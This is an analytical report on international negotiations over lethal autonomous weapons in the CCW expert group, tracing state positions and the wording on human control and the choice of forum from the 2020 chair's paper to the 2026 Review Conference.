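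Wareham dismissed most of what the EU and the United States had proposed. She called it premature to compile existing law or best practices in legal reviews, and the Campaign objected that good practices would come before states had agreed on law. The American side had a similar objection to a treaty that week, calling it premature because states had not yet agreed on substance. Wareham thought political declarations had merit but were not enough for these weapons.

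Both sides could draw on the same finding because Kārkliņš gave the further work two purposes, ensuring compliance with applicable law and responding to ethical concerns. The wording about compliance suits the United States because it implies that the law already contains a standard and that states only have to work out what it requires, which they could do through guidance.

The wording on ethics suits the Campaign's position. Sri Lanka told the group that the real issue was whether to leave life-and-death decisions to a machine at all, "irrespective of how precise the target may be". Clarifying IHL can't resolve that objection, which would apply even to a weapon that complied fully with IHL. Wareham cited both purposes. The American statement on options did not mention ethics.

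The best American argument is that changing technology could make a treaty obsolete. States can revise a list of good practices much more easily than a treaty, and in 2020 they could not say how much human involvement a treaty should require. Human Rights Watch later gave a good answer, which was that a treaty could regulate conduct by requiring human control over the use of force, and so would not have to foresee every type of machine. But this leaves open how much control to require.

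The Campaign's strongest point is that the group had been discussing the question for years without being asked to negotiate, and nothing suggested that more discussion would produce an answer. Negotiating is one way for states to find out what they can accept. China suggested the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which banned them pre-emptively, as a precedent. It is only a partial precedent, because a blinding laser is easier to identify than a weapon with too little human control. Continuing doubt about existing law doesn't prove that the law is inadequate, though Wareham's argument seems to assume it does.

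On the last day, Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, speaking remotely from London, described the week's statements as building blocks for the treaty her organisation wants. She conceded that "the group as a whole may not share the commonalities" that many had identified (Article 36, 2020). To get round the deadlock, she suggested that states that did share them could work together, for example by submitting joint papers.

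Kārkliņš had looked for points that the whole group might accept, which gave reluctant states much influence over the result. Minor instead wanted the willing states to write down a fuller position and build support for it. That would produce clearer texts, but every state would keep its veto in the CCW.

Some treaty supporters were already looking beyond the CCW. Wareham said that if states could not launch negotiations by the Review Conference in December 2021, they should find another forum. On 26 September, the day after the session closed, Austria's foreign minister invited all states to a meeting in Vienna in 2021. Both moves were compatible with Kārkliņš's point that the CCW remained the appropriate framework, but they suggested that some supporters would accept this only for a limited time.

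### Gjorgjinski's plan for the further work

Gjorgjinski tried to organise the next stage on the same Wednesday afternoon. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) describes his proposal to hold informal consultations and appoint "friends of the chair", delegates who lead consultations on a chair's behalf. Bruun describes three work streams, one legal, one technological and one military. These were probably parts of the same plan, with a friend of the chair leading each stream.

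Cuba responded first and spoke for almost ten minutes over two turns, longer than the other six states combined (Austria, Costa Rica, France, Pakistan, South Korea and Venezuela). The records do not include their arguments. Pakistan and Venezuela had criticised the hybrid format, but that doesn't mean they also opposed this plan.

Most of the surviving written reservations concern who would take part and what the streams would leave out. In its 24 September statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the US delegation supported substantive work between sessions but acknowledged that that work had to be as inclusive as possible. Small delegations would have found three parallel sets of meetings hard to staff. The EU accepted an agenda divided into legal, technical and military aspects, but wanted information to pass freely between them and wanted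 states to agree in advance, by consensus, on themes and possible results.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was more hostile. In November, its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020) urged states not to let "narrow workstreams" distract them from deciding which weapons are unacceptable in themselves and how to ensure meaningful human control over the rest. The worry had some basis. Lawyers, engineers and officers can each make progress on details, but deciding how much human control is enough requires all three, and none of the streams was about ethics. However, the full group had not settled how much control was enough either, and smaller meetings might at least have produced text to debate. The streams did not start in 2020, and the November session, where states might have taken up the plan again, did not take place.

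## What became of the six points in 2021 and afterwards?

### Did the September session count?

The group's second session of 2020 did not take place, and the annual meeting of CCW members that November was called off at the last minute. Human Rights Watch partly blames Russia, which objected to the hybrid format and insisted that the September session had "no official status". Russia set out its position in a paper of 13 April 2021. If the other members had accepted it, the only formal debate on Kārkliņš's paper would have been excluded from the record. That month the members agreed in writing on a programme of work, dates and office holders for 2021, and the talks resumed.

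According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Gjorgjinski's Chairperson's Summary (CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.7) came out on 19 April, six days after the Russian paper. It contains his own observations on the September debate and on 30 written submissions. Like the commonalities paper, it was a chair's working paper that did not commit any state. UNODA also lists a 2021 Russian paper on the status of "the summary of the Chairperson", but the title doesn't identify which chair's summary Russia meant.

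Gjorgjinski probably did not work from Kārkliņš's text. He does not cite it in the passages on human control that Human Rights Watch quotes. The closest match is his reference to "human control, involvement or judgement", where Kārkliņš had "human involvement or control". But delegations had used all these words for years, and both chairs were summarising largely the same commentaries, so the match doesn't prove that he borrowed anything.

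The United States, the EU and Human Rights Watch cited the commonalities paper in September 2020, so they certainly used it. For texts from 2021 onwards, the evidence of its influence is that their content is similar to the paper's. But Kārkliņš had summarised positions that governments went on repeating, so much of that content would probably have appeared without his paper.

Gjorgjinski was also more specific than Kārkliņš. He saw "an emerging consensus" that nobody could lawfully use fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. He recorded support for limits on how long and how far a weapon operates, and for a way to deactivate or override it.

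### How Human Rights Watch and Harvard read the record

In July 2021, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic re-examined the September debate in *Areas of Alignment*, looking for the outline of a treaty. They used Gjorgjinski's summary, recordings and their own notes. They found that states favouring new law broadly agreed on combining prohibitions with regulations. At least 13 states objected to using autonomous weapons against people. Cuba wanted rules that became stricter as a weapon's autonomy and lethality increased, and Argentina wanted to restrict self-learning.

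The same report shows that supporters of "human control" meant different things by it. Mexico and Sweden wanted humans to control the use of force. Most states that addressed the question spoke of controlling the weapons system, and Argentina, Costa Rica and South Africa wanted both.

Human Rights Watch concluded that "a majority of CCW states parties" agreed on the need for a new treaty. Only 56 of the 125 members attended the September session, so that session alone can't establish a majority, but the claim might hold if one counts the absent members for whom the NAM and the Arab Group spoke. The report also measured convergence on treaty structure, largely among states that already wanted new law, whereas Kārkliņš had looked for points that opponents of a treaty could accept too.

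### The 2021 deadline

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium chaired the group in 2021. He began with online consultations from 28 June to 2 July. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapons show the imperative of prohibition* describes how participants discussed their recent written submissions there. By then, some governments were writing joint papers, as Minor had suggested in September. Brazil, Chile and Mexico proposed elements leading to a legally binding instrument, and Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay submitted another joint paper.

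The formal session opened on 3 August, and Reaching Critical Will lists papers that Pecsteen circulated on 6 and 9 August. After the session, Moyes (2021) wrote in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* that the conversation had been "transformed". He thought it had settled on a combination of prohibitions and regulations, and called this "a major political achievement".

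Kārkliņš was right about the vocabulary but too hopeful that states would agree. The group failed to agree on a substantive report, and the results were recorded only in a chair's summary. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the summary listed elements that the group had considered "as a possible basis for consensus". Several restated existing law, namely that IHL binds states, parties to conflicts and individuals, and that machines have no obligations under it. Another would have required states to ensure that a human operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context". This was close to the wording the United States preferred, but states still did not agree on it.

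The Sixth Review Conference met on 13–17 December 2021. Pecsteen presented the group's report on the first day, and Russia was the first state to respond, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. The conference kept the group going and asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted in the group's 2022 report, published by the United Nations. It also told the group to take existing CCW protocols into account as examples, which gave treaty supporters a little encouragement, but it did not open negotiations. The year therefore kept the subject in the CCW but added no agreed recommendations on the law, human control or legal reviews.

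### Four points that reached agreed text

In 2023, CCW members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording repeated in later UN meeting reports. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the work from 2024 to 2026 and kept revising a "rolling text", a draft that delegations amended over 30 days of formal meetings.

The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. An AFP story in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), puts the agreement on the following day, possibly because In den Bosch proposed on the Friday evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The Seventh Review Conference endorsed the elements in November, so they now have the backing of CCW members as a whole.

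The first of Kārkliņš's points, that IHL applies, is in the elements and remains as undisputed as it was in 2019. The argument over whether IHL is enough has hardly changed. Russia said in September 2026 that IHL applies fully and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had only confirmed general principles, without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). In a new mandate, the review conference has asked the group to consider the same question, whether states need to codify and develop IHL.

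The life-cycle point entered agreed text earlier, in a narrower form. In 2023, the group agreed that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The 2026 elements add ways to reduce risk at various stages. This makes more sense than applying all eleven Guiding Principles to the life cycle, as Kārkliņš did.

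National measures have gained the most detail. Under the elements, states should operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set appropriate limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation. People should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. Kārkliņš left such specific measures out of his list, but they had consensus six years later.

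It is less clear how much the measures oblige anyone to do. On the last day of the session, Turkey stated for the record that sentences containing "must" reflected only existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as it was already bound. The full statement is in a United Nations transcript.

Turkey applied this reasoning to legal reviews. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and said that each state would conduct the reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". The United States had taken much the same position in its 2020 commentary. The point on legal reviews appears in agreed text, but states still disagree about the underlying law.

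The new text may also make it harder to decide what to review. States now have a "working characterization" of LAWS, not a legal definition. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination".

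In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains why the change could matter. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several weapons may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the characterization could oblige states to review equipment that is not a weapon, merely because it might feed data to one. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari is not convinced. The difficulty is a good example of the "unique characteristics" that Kārkliņš said reviewers must consider.

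### Human control

Kārkliņš recorded in 2020 that states still needed to determine the type and extent of human involvement or control. They have since agreed that some control is required, but the wording has changed at every stage.

| Text | Wording | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Kārkliņš's paper, September 2020 | "human involvement or control" | Chair's own view |
| Gjorgjinski's summary, April 2021 | "human control, involvement or judgement" | Chair's own view |
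| Pecsteen's summary, 2021 | A human "exercises judgement" | Considered, not agreed |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Provisional |
| GGE report, September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Agreed by consensus |

Delegations took the last change, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", seriously. The new wording leaves open whether "human" applies to "control". Greece told the group that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States had objected to "human control" as a stand-alone phrase in 2019, and seven years later the phrase is still absent from the main formula of the consensus text.

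In den Bosch presented the requirement as a way to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Bruun found the same view of control as a means in the 2020 record, and sceptics can accept it more easily than a moral rule. In den Bosch didn't mention ethics when he outlined the elements to CCW members, although Kārkliņš had made ethical concerns a second purpose of the further work. The ICRC still wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users can't predict. It says the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, but the final text doesn't include it.

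States read the agreed words differently. Turkey said the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission limits that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander could exercise most of the control before launch, which is close to what the United States argued in 2020. Brazil wanted a person to be able to supervise an attack and stop it.

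Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control was important for compliance with IHL, but that each state should choose its form and methods. Austria told the same meeting that humans "must always remain in control" and that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. Both statements are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both governments say control matters, but they disagree about who decides how much is enough, a question Kārkliņš left for further work.

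Austria also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In den Bosch called the same report "a monumental result". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

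### Is the CCW still the right forum?

Mary Wareham had said in 2020 that supporters of a treaty should use another forum if the CCW could not launch negotiations by December 2021. It could not. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, including on ethics and the role of humans in the use of force. This opened a second track in New York, where no single state has a veto, but the Assembly also urged states to address the problem through the Geneva group.

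Japan sent its views in May 2024 and strongly supported staying in the CCW. It argued that rules need the participation of states with advanced technology to be effective. But a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, which weakens this argument. By May 2026, for example, 111 states had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, compared with 128 in the convention itself. A reluctant military power that takes part in the talks can veto the text, and it can still decline to join any protocol that is adopted.

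The General Assembly followed up with consultations under resolution 79/62. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, records that In den Bosch briefed participants on the Geneva group's work. He said CCW members wanted the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group needed until September 2026.

Most treaty supporters have used the New York track to put pressure on the CCW without abandoning it. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW" on the basis of the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) described this as a highlight of the session. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)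 reported that the number of such states had passed 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign is now called, reported that 66 of them belonged to the CCW. That is just over half of the membership, enough to win a vote, but the CCW does not decide by voting.

Opponents of a treaty also support keeping the talks in the CCW. At the September 2026 meeting, Russia called the CCW the "best possible platform" and said that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain called it "uniquely suited" to the work. Austria, by contrast, wanted to use it to negotiate a protocol. Both sides therefore still support Kārkliņš's sixth point, as they did in 2020, though for incompatible reasons.

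The convention has been working badly. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that it opened with a dispute over observers' rights in which Russia held up the proceedings. Members failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure.

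Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to proceed to negotiations within the CCW. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

At the conference, the United States wanted a non-binding document because states could update it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It wanted a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol in 2027. All except Panama had signed the nine-state commentary in 2020.

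On 20 November, the conference gave the group until 2028 to draft an instrument, again without prejudging its nature, and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. As 日本時事新聞 points out, the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, was critical of the result, and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The decision does go further than the 2023 mandate, because the group must now write the instrument itself and not only its elements. The next session starts on 1 March 2027. The group must also agree by consensus on any recommendation for a protocol, so the United States, Russia, Israel and Belarus can each block one. All four voted against negotiations in October, as did North Korea, which does not belong to the CCW.
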